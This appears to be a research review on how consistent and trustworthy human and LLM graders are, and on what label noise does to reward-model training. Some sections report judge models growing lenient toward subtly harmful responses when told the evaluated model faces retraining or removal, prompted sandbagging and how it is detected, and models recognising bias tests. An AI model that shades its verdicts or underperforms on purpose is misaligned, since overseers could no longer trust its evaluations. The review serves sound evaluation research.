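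Some providers also return a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the system that produced the response. The code is worth saving but proves little. Two of the four providers that Zhu and Zhang tested never returned one. OpenAI returned 19 different codes during one day's tests, and rankings with the same code matched no more often than rankings with different codes. DeepSeek's code never changed, yet its rankings matched only 88% of the time.

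A better way to detect an update is to have the judge rescore a fixed set of items at regular intervals. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would be enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, with a probability of at least 86% for each. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, would take about 100 essays. If the scores on the fixed set shift, the manager should analyse the verdicts from before and after separately, as if they came from two different judges.

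## What do altered repeats reveal that exact repeats miss?

An exact repeat can't expose an error that the grader makes every time, but an altered repeat, such as an order swap, sometimes can.

### One pair, four showings

Suppose a judge always prefers whichever response comes first. It receives the same two replies, X and Y, four times, twice in each order:

| Order of the replies | Preferred reply, first time | Preferred reply, second time |
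|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | X | X |
| Y, then X | Y | Y |

The verdicts match within each row, where the pair is repeated exactly, but conflict within each column, where the order is swapped. This will happen on every pair in the batch, so the judge agrees with itself on 100% of exact repeats and 0% of order swaps. A judge that really preferred X would have X in all four cells.

### How strong is position bias?

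Norman and colleagues gave 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders. They measured position bias as |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is the share of verdicts for the response in position A. Each response appears once in each position, so a judge with no position bias should choose A and B equally often, however much the responses differ in quality. The measure is 0 for such a judge and 0.5 for one that always picks the first response or always picks the second, because it ignores the direction of the bias.

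The table shows five of the 16 judges that also took the exact-repeat test:

| Judge | Test-retest reliability (alpha) | Position bias | Pairs with a different verdict after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 0.004 | 9.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

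A team that chose its judge by exact repeats alone would have picked Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strongest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on both measures.

Several of the stronger judges had almost no position bias, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest at 0.002. But a newer or more capable model isn't always less biased. GPT-5.4's bias was 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2's was 0.094.

A low position bias can also hide many changed verdicts. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first in both orders on 10% of pairs, and whichever comes second in both orders on another 10%. These cancel out, so its position bias is 0, although its verdict changes on 20% of pairs. Something similar may have happened with MiniMax M2.7, but it was also one of the least consistent judges on exact repeats, so some of its changes were probably noise. The share of changed verdicts is therefore worth reporting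 alongside the bias.

The two measures can't be converted into each other here. If every verdict were A or B, the bias could be at most half the share of changed verdicts, yet for Qwen 3 8B it is slightly larger than the whole share. Ties may be the reason, because if they count towards the total, a judge that often declares a tie will have a P(A) below 0.5 even without a position bias. The size of Qwen's bias is therefore uncertain, but noise can't explain why a judge that almost always gave the same verdict on exact repeats changed it on 18.9% of swapped pairs.

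A common remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments. If a judge always picks the first response, all its verdicts become ties, which are uninformative but not misleading.

### Consistent but wrong

An order swap won't expose an error that the judge makes in both orders. Checking for those errors requires correct answers, which JudgeBench has. In Norman and colleagues' results, three judges were almost equally consistent on its exact repeats but differed greatly in accuracy:

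| Judge | Test-retest reliability (alpha) | Items with a different verdict after a swap | Agreement with correct answers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.88 |

Here, swapping the order of the responses separated the weak judge from the strong ones. Swaps can also establish a judge's minimum error rate. If only one response is correct, a judge that changes its verdict after a swap must be wrong at least once. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench items, so at least 19% of its verdicts across the two orders were wrong. Its actual error rate was about a third.

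Human judgment is the usual standard for open-ended responses. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compares two small judge models that run on a local computer. The judges scored 300 answers by a small language model from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
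| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |

The more consistent judge, LLaMA-3-8B, was further from the human scores. It scored the answers 23 points too high on average and repeated that error each time. The difference between the judges in distance from the human scores is much clearer than the difference in correlation, which may be due to chance because the confidence intervals overlap widely.

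Inconsistency explains almost none of the gap between the model judges and people. Each judge's repeated scores had an average standard deviation of less than half a point, and the scores of any two people correlated at 0.967 on average, so correcting the judges' correlations with people for noise would barely raise them. The study had only two judges, which is too few to show that more consistent judges are generally less accurate.

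Some systems treat a model's agreement with itself as a measure of confidence and accept an answer if the model keeps giving it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this idea on exam questions rather than grading. Students on a graduate course ran each question 50 times at temperature 1.0. On the questions from GPQA, a collection of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the 2025 model GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results. In 48% of those consistent results, that answer was wrong.

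Answers that a model gave more consistently were still more often right. This held for every combination of model, prompt and test that Ding examined, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. Some GPQA questions may also have had wrong answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they were.

Ding then shuffled the answer options for 48 questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same in the original order and two random orders for 56% of questions, compared with 35% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each most common answer was drawn from 50 responses, so random sampling probably explains only part of the change. The models seem to have been consistent on exact repeats partly because the options stayed in the same order.

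Asking a different model may not catch the remaining errors either. On 15 of the shared GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance.

### Rewording the instructions

Researchers can alter the judge's instructions too. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven models four versions of the same grading instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms.

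They analysed the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam's designers use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the answers. Here each response takes the place of a student and has an unknown quality, θ. Each version of the instructions takes the place of an exam question. The probability that a response gets a score of at least k is:

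P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the quality, θ, at which a response has an even chance of scoring k or more. With a larger α, the scores distinguish more sharply between good and bad responses. For example, if α is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, a response with a quality of 1.0 has a 73% chance of scoring 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but a response's quality is the same in all of them.

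Choi and colleagues then measured how much quality varied among responses with the same score. They calculated this for each of the four versions and divided the standard deviation of the results by their mean. If the results were 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42, the ratio would be about 0.04. They treated ratios up to 0.10 as stable.

No model was stable on every criterion. When GPT-4o-mini graded news summaries, the ratio was 0.04 for relevance but 0.92 for consistency with the article, even though it gave both scores in the same reply. Small changes to the instructions may therefore affect one criterion but not another. Defining the criteria in more detail often made the results more stable.

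The ratio does not detect a uniform shift in scores. If the synonyms made a judge score every response exactly one point higher, the same responses would still share a score and the ratio would not change, so the scores are worth comparing directly as well. A team also needs exact repeats of each version to know how much of the variation comes from the wording.

### Do the preferences form a ranking?

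A judge can pass both exact repeats and order swaps and still have circular, or intransitive, preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Amidei proposed checking human graders for these.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called Sage that checks for circles in a judge's preferences and for conflicting verdicts when the order of two responses is swapped. It has 650 questions with six responses each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of responses to each question in both orders and can declare a tie. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the responses. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, so they are closer in quality.

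Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 general-purpose models in the main comparison. Its verdicts conflicted on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard pairs when the order within the pair was swapped. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of these conflicts were probably noise rather than position bias.

Sage's transitivity score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.08 on the hard version, out of 30 verdicts per question. Nearly all of this comes from pairs where the verdict changed when the order was swapped. If a judge prefers X in one order and Y in the other, no ranking can fit both verdicts, so at least one has to change. Conflicts on 25% of the 15 pairs therefore add at least 3.75 to the score, which leaves only about 0.33, or one extra verdict for every three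 questions. For this judge, checking for circular preferences added little to what the order swaps had shown.

Feng and colleagues also tested 20 graduate students on a sample of 50 questions, and the students' verdicts conflicted on 33.2% of the hard pairs. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so this figure includes ordinary differences of opinion and doesn't measure self-agreement. It therefore doesn't show that people contradict themselves more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro does.

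Judges may apply different standards to different pairs of responses to the same question. When a judge first wrote criteria for each question and then used them for every pair, the rate of conflicts after a swap fell by 16.1%. This supports the explanation, though written criteria may also reduce random variation.

### Asking the same thing in two ways

Another check is to request the same judgment in a different form. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of someone's preferences and asked them to put a money value on flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

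Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $200 for room A and $260 for room B. If A costs $150 and B costs $180, A is worth $50 more than its price to the person, and B is worth $80 more. B should therefore remain the better offer until its price rises by $30. The researchers also asked directly how much B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally attractive. If the model answers that B must become $10 cheaper, that implies A is the better offer, which contradicts the model's earlier estimates.

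Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. The two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 41.7% to 87.5% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. They usually disagreed about the amount, and clearly favoured different offers in only 2.1% to 12.5% of cases.

Teams that score chatbot responses separately and treat the higher score as a preference may get a different result than if they compared the responses directly. Feng and colleagues tested how often judges' separate scores matched their direct comparisons. The two agreed at most 77.7% of the time on the easy version of Sage and 41.5% on the hard version. Some of the disagreement may come from similar responses that received the same score, since judges might still favor one in a direct comparison.

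### Is it still the same item?

The main objection to altered repeats is that the alteration may change the correct verdict. A careful grader would then change their verdict and look inconsistent. If rewording changes the correct verdict on 10% of items, even a perfect grader will look inconsistent on those items.

This problem is more serious for some alterations than others. Swapping the order of two responses is usually safe, unless one of them contains a phrase such as "as the previous answer explained". The money test depends on more assumptions. One is that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent, which may be false for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't tell whether people would have passed.

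Rewording is the hardest alteration to defend because it can change the meaning. Choi and colleagues regard a complete rewrite of the instructions as a new test, so they changed only a few words. But even their synonyms may have changed the meaning. In one set of instructions, a model replaced "consistent" with "coherent", although the judge already had to score coherence separately. The reworded harm prompts that people rated may also have changed in meaning.

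A manager can check the alterations before using them. Suppose the manager rewords 100 prompts. Two or more careful readers, who are not being tested as graders, compare each original with its new version and decide whether the correct verdict should stay the same. The manager removes any item on which a reader says no. The manager also deliberately changes the meaning of 20 of the 100 prompts without telling the readers which ones. If the readers approve six of those 20, they are missing about 30% of real changes, and the remaining items need a closer look.

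Items with known answers allow a stronger check that the altered version is equivalent to the original. For a maths problem, someone can solve the new version without seeing the original and confirm that the same response is still correct. For matters of taste, the manager can randomly assign people to judge either the original or the new version, then compare the two groups' verdicts. If the verdicts clearly differ, the wording matters to people too, so a judge's change of verdict may be reasonable. A small difference is weaker evidence that the versions are equivalent, especially if only a few people judged each item.

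The manager should then show the grader each version twice, as in the four-cell example. Suppose the verdict changes on 6% of exact repeats, for both the original and the reworded items, but on 20% of comparisons between the two versions. Noise alone would change about 6% of those comparisons too, so the rewording affected the verdicts. The readers' decisions help show whether the grader was wrong to respond to it.

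The test should also include alterations that ought to change the verdict, because a grader that presses "A" without reading will pass every test in which only the prompt's wording changes. The manager could add a serious factual error to the better response and check that the grader then prefers the other one. The damaged translations served this purpose for crowd workers. The manager needs the same check when changing the stated stakes, since a grader that ignores the instructions will give the same verdict regardless of the stakes.

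## Can repeated items expose a careless or strategic grader?

A grader who guesses will often contradict their earlier answers, so exact repeats can expose them. A strategic grader, whose answers serve some aim other than grading correctly, may never contradict themselves. No known study has caught a strategic grader through exact repeats alone. Changing an item's context, or looking for odd patterns across many answers, is more likely to expose one.

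### Five graders

Suppose every pair in a batch contains one reply from company X's chatbot and one from a rival's. X's reply is better in half of the pairs, and it comes first in half of them. The batch also contains some easy gold items with the same mixture. The table shows how five graders would do in the long run:

| Grader | Exact repeats that match | Order swaps with the same reply preferred | Gold items correct |
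|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first reply | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks X's reply | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Picks X's reply if the instructions mention X's contract, and otherwise reads carefully | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Exact repeats expose only the grader who guesses. Order swaps also expose the grader with an extreme position bias, and gold items expose the one who always favours X, though that grader would get a perfect score if X's reply were correct on every gold item. The fifth of these graders passes all three tests because nothing in this batch mentions the contract.

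A milder bias can pass the gold items too. Suppose 70% of pairs are clear and 30% are close. A careful grader gives matching answers on 98% of the clear pairs and 70% of the close ones, or about 90% overall. A second grader is just as careful with the clear pairs but always picks X's reply on the close ones. This bias raises their self-agreement to about 99%, because they give the same answer every time on the pairs where the first grader wavers. Gold items tend to be clear, so the second grader also does well on them.

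Self-agreement is still worth using despite this weakness, because removing graders who disagree with the majority can silence minority views. *ARTICLE* (2024) proposes it for this reason as a way to check people who label offensive language. Someone who calls one attack on an ethnic group highly offensive and a harsher attack on the same group inoffensive has contradicted themselves, whatever anyone else thinks. But this check will also miss graders who are consistently biased.

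### The same item in a different context

To find the fifth grader, the manager needs a matched-context test, which shows the same item twice but changes one detail of the context, such as the supposed author of a reply or the consequences of a low score. The correct verdict should stay the same. For example, the manager could label a reply as X's in one showing and as the rival's in the other. This exposes a grader who relies on the label, but not one who recognises X's writing style.

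*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this kind on model judges. The test used 1,520 responses to prompts from MT-Bench and two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. Each response was safe, subtly harmful or misleading, openly harmful, or a refusal. Three judges labelled every response as safe or unsafe in each of four contexts, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

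The baseline prompt did not mention consequences. The other three each added a message about what would happen to the models under evaluation. One said that low-scoring models would be retrained, another that they would be permanently removed from service, and the third that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

The messages had their clearest effect on subtly harmful responses. The table shows how often each judge called the HarmBench responses of this kind unsafe:

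| Judge | Baseline | Retraining | Removal | Wider deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The largest fall on the two safety benchmarks was from 33.1% to 23.3%, which means the judge flagged 30% fewer of these responses after the promise of wider deployment.

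The leniency was much clearer on the HarmBench benchmark than on WildGuard, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as consistent. Across all judges, messages and kinds of response, the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 30 of 36 comparisons on HarmBench and rose in three. On WildGuard, it fell in 16 and rose in 13.

### Was the shift larger than noise?

The total of 18,240 is 1,520 responses times four contexts times three judges, so each judge saw each response once per context. The study didn't repeat the baseline, so it has no direct measure of how much the verdicts would have changed between runs without any message. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which ran at a temperature of 0.6, while the other two judges ran at 0.

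A fall of 9.8 points means a net change of about 15 of the 150 responses. If this judge changes its verdict on 20% of exact repeats, two identical runs would differ on about 30 responses, but most of the changes would cancel out, typically leaving a net difference of five or six. A net difference as large as 15 would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 such pairs of runs. The fall is less surprising, though, because it was the largest of 72 comparisons.

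Gupta and colleagues checked whether more verdicts changed in one direction than in the other, which noise alone shouldn't cause. Several of the largest shifts passed this test. But the researchers chose those shifts for their size, which makes chance results more likely to pass.

The three messages also share one baseline. If the judge was unusually strict in the baseline run, all three messages would appear to make it more lenient, so the 72 comparisons are not independent evidence. The researchers also grouped their requests by context, so if the service ran the model differently during one group, the difference would look like an effect of the message.

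The effect on the subtly harmful HarmBench responses was probably real, since all three judges became more lenient after every message, but its size is less certain. A second baseline run would have added 4,560 judgments, or a quarter more work, while mixing the contexts in random order would have required no extra judgments.

The study also lacked a neutral message. The baseline prompt was a single sentence, while the others added a paragraph marked as important. A judge might react to any such paragraph, even one about where the results will be stored. A neutral paragraph of the same length would separate the effect of the stakes from that of the extra text.

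### Strategy or sensitivity to context?

Even a real shift in grading doesn't show that the judge had a goal. Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment message to make judges stricter, because mistakes would affect more people. The message made them more lenient instead, and the researchers concluded that the judges had probably learned a general habit of avoiding conflict and were not reasoning about consequences.

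The direction of the shift can't settle this. A judge that favoured the model under evaluation would be lenient after all three messages, since high scores always led to the better outcome for that model. But the results for MT-Bench refusals count against this explanation, because a judge protecting the model would have become more lenient towards refusals too. All three judges called refusals unsafe more often after every message. For DeepSeek-V3, the share rose from 55.0% to 66.3% when low scores meant removal. For DeepSeek-R1, the detailed results cover only about ten of the 80 refusals.

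The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgments and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search may not have worked properly.

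A better test for strategy would reverse the link between scores and outcomes. Researchers could tell the judge in one context that low scores will lead to the model's removal, and in another that high scores will. A judge that protects the model should give higher scores in the first context and lower scores in the second. A judge that becomes lenient whenever a prompt mentions serious consequences should give higher scores in both. Repeating items within each context would show how much of either change was noise.

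### Keep the copies apart

Showing a grader both versions of an item together may reveal little about how it would judge either one alone. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether five recent models treated people differently based on the race and gender suggested by their names. The models assessed job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in groups of four.

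When the four applications in a group were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. They also tied every group in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. The instructions allowed ties, so equal ranks were a reasonable answer for otherwise identical applications, and the ties don't show whether the models were biased.

The models also nearly always recognised the test. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for every group of applications that were identical except for the names. When the models replied in their own words, 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test.

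Giving the models a list of purposes made recognition look more common than it was. With the list, they also chose the fairness test for 74% of groups that mixed stronger and weaker applications but did not differ in race or gender. In their own words, they described only 5% of those groups as a fairness test, and 0% of applications shown singly.

The study can't show whether recognition or the identical content caused the ties, because every group that the models easily recognised also contained identical applications. Either way, the manager should put repeated items in separate sessions. A model judge that gets each copy in its own call may still recognise a test, but it can't see an earlier verdict to match.

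The same applies to matched-context tests. If one conversation shows the same reply twice, labelled once as X's and once as the rival's, the purpose of the test is obvious.

Separate sessions make it easier to compare different items by mistake. In a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, the schedule gave weaker applications to Black names, which made the models seem to start rating those applicants lower when the researchers reworded the instructions. Even with the original instructions, those applications had averaged 2.96 out of 5, against 3.39 for those with White names. The effect almost vanished once the researchers compared the same applications. A matched-context test needs the same items in every context, not just the same number.

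### Patterns across many answers

A grader's answers may also form an unlikely pattern even if no item appears twice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to look for such patterns in models' answers to safety tests. Models took the place of students, and safety prompts took the place of exam questions.

A person-fit statistic measures how likely a model's whole pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability and the difficulty of each item. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of five easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of five hard ones. It has about a 35% chance of passing all the easy items and failing all the hard ones. Passing only three particular easy items and two particular hard ones gives the same total score but is about 6,600 times less likely.

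The researchers told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models got this instruction for every item, while others got it only for the type of harm they normally handled worst, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The paper calls this sandbagging, which usually means doing badly on purpose, although here the instruction was meant to make models look safer than usual. The researchers set the cut-off to flag 10% of models behaving normally.

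| Where the model changed its behaviour | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Its weakest type of harm | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

A selective change is detectable because the model does unexpectedly well on some items and normally on the rest. A model that becomes more cautious on every item mostly looks like a naturally cautious one. Comparing models' estimated ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate flagged 84% of those that had changed on every item. Combining this comparison with the check for uneven performance caught at least 94% of each kind of changed model, though either check can also wrongly flag an honest model.

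The models in this experiment were taking tests, not grading, and had been told to change their behaviour. A model that had learned to hide a strategy might be harder to catch. The same idea could still work for graders if many of them judge the same gold items. A judge that favours X only on medical questions would get easy medical items wrong and harder items on other topics right. But a judge that is slightly lenient about everything would look like any other lenient judge unless the manager had its earlier scores.

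As with the flagging rule for guessers, most flags would be false alarms if only 1% of judges were selectively biased.

Counting how often a grader gives each answer can help expose a strategic one. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, told three small models to do badly on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Two of them barely changed, but Llama-3-8B began choosing option E about half the time, and continued to do so after Cacioli moved every answer to a different position. Its accuracy was 72% when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

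Llama's preference for E was clear only across the whole test. It chose the same letter before and after the move on just 37% of questions, so an analyst who compared only pairs of answers could have missed the preference. A model that chose wrong answers by their content would not show such a preference for one letter.

These checks can also miss guessing. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), a simulated model that kept a random 80% of its answers, whether or not they were right, passed the first validity screen. On exact repeats, such a model would agree with itself only 68% of the time.

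Exact repeats also show how much difference to expect when nothing has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same items on different occasions. The scores differed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another, which used a different scoring method. A 10% change in a grader's verdicts would therefore be striking on the first benchmark but not on the second.

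### What happens when pay depends on consistency?

People who label for money may try to finish with as little effort as possible. *GENIE* (2021), which describes a system for organising human evaluations of machine-written text, reports that some labellers answered correctly at first and then began choosing arbitrary labels. These labellers were few but could complete up to half of the tasks. *GENIE* used gold items rather than duplicates to catch them. The gold items included both correct and incorrect examples, since a labeller who approves everything would pass a test that contained only correct ones.

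Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose paying labellers partly according to their self-agreement on hidden duplicates. They assume that a labeller takes care over a share η of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. Even on the items labelled with care, there is a small chance, δ, that the second answer is no better than a guess. The expected self-agreement is then:

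self-agreement = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a labeller who is careful with every item matches on 95% of repeats, and one who is careful with half the items matches on 72.5%. The 72.5% figure assumes that a labeller who is careful with an item the first time is also careful with it the second time. If being careful the first time made no difference to being careful the second time, the half-careful labeller would match on only about 61%.

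The main advantage of repeating items is that it doesn't penalise unusual tastes, as comparing a grader's labels with an expert's might. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that, on three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per person to judge effort reliably, even under favourable assumptions.

They consider paying labellers either a fixed bonus for matching on enough repeats or an amount proportional to the number of matches. A fixed bonus encourages people to do just enough to pass. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. A labeller with a true self-agreement of 85% passes about 83% of the time with 20 repeats, but almost always with 500, so with 500 there is little reason to aim for 95%. Proportional pay rewards every improvement, and in their model it approaches the ideal result faster as the number of repeats grows.

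Repeated items can miss careless graders who follow a simple rule instead of choosing at random. Suppose a company pays each grader $100 multiplied by the share of repeated items on which their answers match. Someone who spends ten hours reading every reply and matches on 90% earns $90. Someone who always picks the longer reply can finish in an hour, match every time and earn $100. Someone who chooses at random earns $50 on average, and would earn more by always picking the longer reply.

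Labellers could also ask a chatbot for the answers, which would probably raise their pay because model judges at temperature 0 are often more consistent than people. Others might keep a record of their answers and look up any item that seemed familiar. Conscientious labellers would lose money if they noticed a mistake in their first answer and corrected it on the repeat. Liu, Wang and colleagues make a mathematical case for the pay rule, so we don't know how often real labellers would respond in these ways.

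Gold items can catch some of these shortcuts if they look like ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of gold item on 90 online workers: ordinary preference pairs with a clear answer, and items containing an obvious instruction, such as "Please select the first option". Accuracy on the remaining items differed more between workers who passed and workers who failed when the gold items were ordinary-looking pairs. The researchers suggest using from a few tens to a hundred gold items, because labellers can game a small set more easily.

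The ordinary-looking pairs were chosen because a reward model was most confident about them. This method is quick, and on most of the six datasets tested, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of such pairs. But a labeller who copies answers from a good chatbot would probably also pass the check. Human experts should therefore write or check some of the gold items, and include ones that models often get wrong.

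The manager should also include gold items on which the likely shortcuts fail, such as pairs in which the shorter reply is clearly better. If a labeller's match rate is low, reviewing their work is safer than automatically deducting pay. Labellers should be able to say that a pair is too close to call, and to correct an earlier answer without losing money.

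## What do the inconsistency rates mean for reward model training data?

A reward model can learn from labels that are sometimes wrong, because it learns from many similar pairs. The harm from inconsistent labels depends on why labellers changed their answers and whether their errors tend to favour the same kind of response.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a reward, r. The chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

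P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1.39 gives 80%, and a gap of 2.94 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the dataset's labels as probable as possible. If labellers chose the more detailed reply in 80% of many similar comparisons, the reward model learns a gap of about 1.39 in favour of detail.

The model therefore allows for inconsistency. Someone with an 80% preference for A will choose B one time in five without making a mistake.

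### Slips and close calls

The people who compared the same chatbot replies twice, three days apart, agreed with themselves 68% of the time. If they were all equally reliable on every pair, they departed from their usual answer on 20% of showings. Two very different labellers could produce this figure:

- Sam has a clear preference on every pair but slips on 20% of them, for example by misreading a reply or pressing the wrong button.
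- Chloe never slips, but every pair is a close call for her. She prefers one reply 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, depending on what she happens to be thinking about.

Chloe and Sam both match their earlier answers on 68% of repeats, and a reward model trained on either person's labels would learn a reward gap of 1.39. That is correct for Chloe but much smaller than Sam's real gap.

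Developers can correct for slips by changing the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The same correction works for reward models:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss for the label as given − e × loss for the label reversed) / (1 − 2e)

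If e is the chance that a label is wrong, the correction in effect changes the share of labels that favour A from q to (q − e)/(1 − 2e). With q at 80% and e at 20%, the corrected share is 0.6/0.6, or 100%. This is right for Sam, who would always choose A if he stopped slipping.

For Chloe, the correction counts the same uncertainty twice. In the Bradley-Terry model, a modest reward gap already accounts for her changes of mind, but the correction treats them as mistakes and removes them. Her 80% preference becomes a certainty, so the reward gap grows without limit. If she had a 70% preference on other pairs, the same correction would raise it to 83% and nearly double the gap, from 0.85 to 1.61.

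Most labellers probably slip sometimes and also face close calls. A formula in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which studies the choices of language models, allows for both:

P(A preferred to B) = α/2 + (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry probability

The grader chooses at random on a share α of the comparisons and follows the Bradley-Terry model on the rest. When one response is clearly better, the Bradley-Terry choices are almost never wrong and about half of the random choices are, so the error rate is about α/2.

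A manager can therefore estimate the slip rate from duplicates of obvious pairs. Sam would still give matching answers on only 68% of these, whereas someone like Chloe would give matching answers on nearly all of them. Suppose the team's self-agreement is 68% overall but 90.5% on obvious pairs. The error-rate formula gives an e of 5% for the obvious pairs, so the manager should correct for a slip rate of 5% instead of 20%.

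### The effect on training

Suppose labellers truly prefer A 95% of the time, and then a random 20% of the labels flip. The share favouring A falls to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 2.94 to 1.21. The table shows what happens to other preferences:

| True preference for A | True reward gap | Preference after 20% flips | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
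| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The better response still gets the higher reward, but the gaps between rewards shrink, and the largest gaps shrink most. The fitted gap can't exceed 1.39 however bad the worse response is, so the reward model gives similar rewards to a poor reply and a terrible one.

This matters when developers use the rewards to train a language model, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal solution, a reward gap between two responses multiplies the original model's odds of writing the better one rather than the worse one by exp(gap/β). If β is 1, a gap of 2.94 multiplies those odds by about 19, but a gap of 1.21 multiplies them by only about 3.3.

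If every reward gap has shrunk by the same factor, weakening the penalty can make up for it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes noise of this kind, in which labellers act as if every pair were half as far apart in quality. Their accuracy on a pair they would have labelled correctly 90% of the time then drops to 75%. Random flips are harder to undo by rescaling. Multiplying every reward by about 2.4 restores the gap for the 95% preference to 2.94, but it also makes the 60% preference look like 64% and the 99% preference look like 96%.

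### The effect on testing

Developers test a reward model by checking how often it prefers the same response as the labeller on new pairs. If a random 20% of these test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores only 80%. One that is right 90% of the time scores:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

A ten-point difference in accuracy between two reward models therefore appears as six points. Detecting a given difference takes nearly three times as many test pairs as it would with perfect labels.

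The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices that people had marked "much better". When people saw these comparisons again, they preferred the same reply 73.9% of the time, so even a perfect model would be expected to score only about 85%. But the self-agreement figure comes from just 46 repeats, and its confidence interval implies a highest achievable score anywhere from 72% to 91%. More repeats would help show whether the reward model is already as good as these labels can measure or still has a lot of room to improve.

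### Random and systematic errors

With enough data, a reward model can average out random flips because they favour neither response, but more labels don't remove systematic errors, which favour a particular kind of response.

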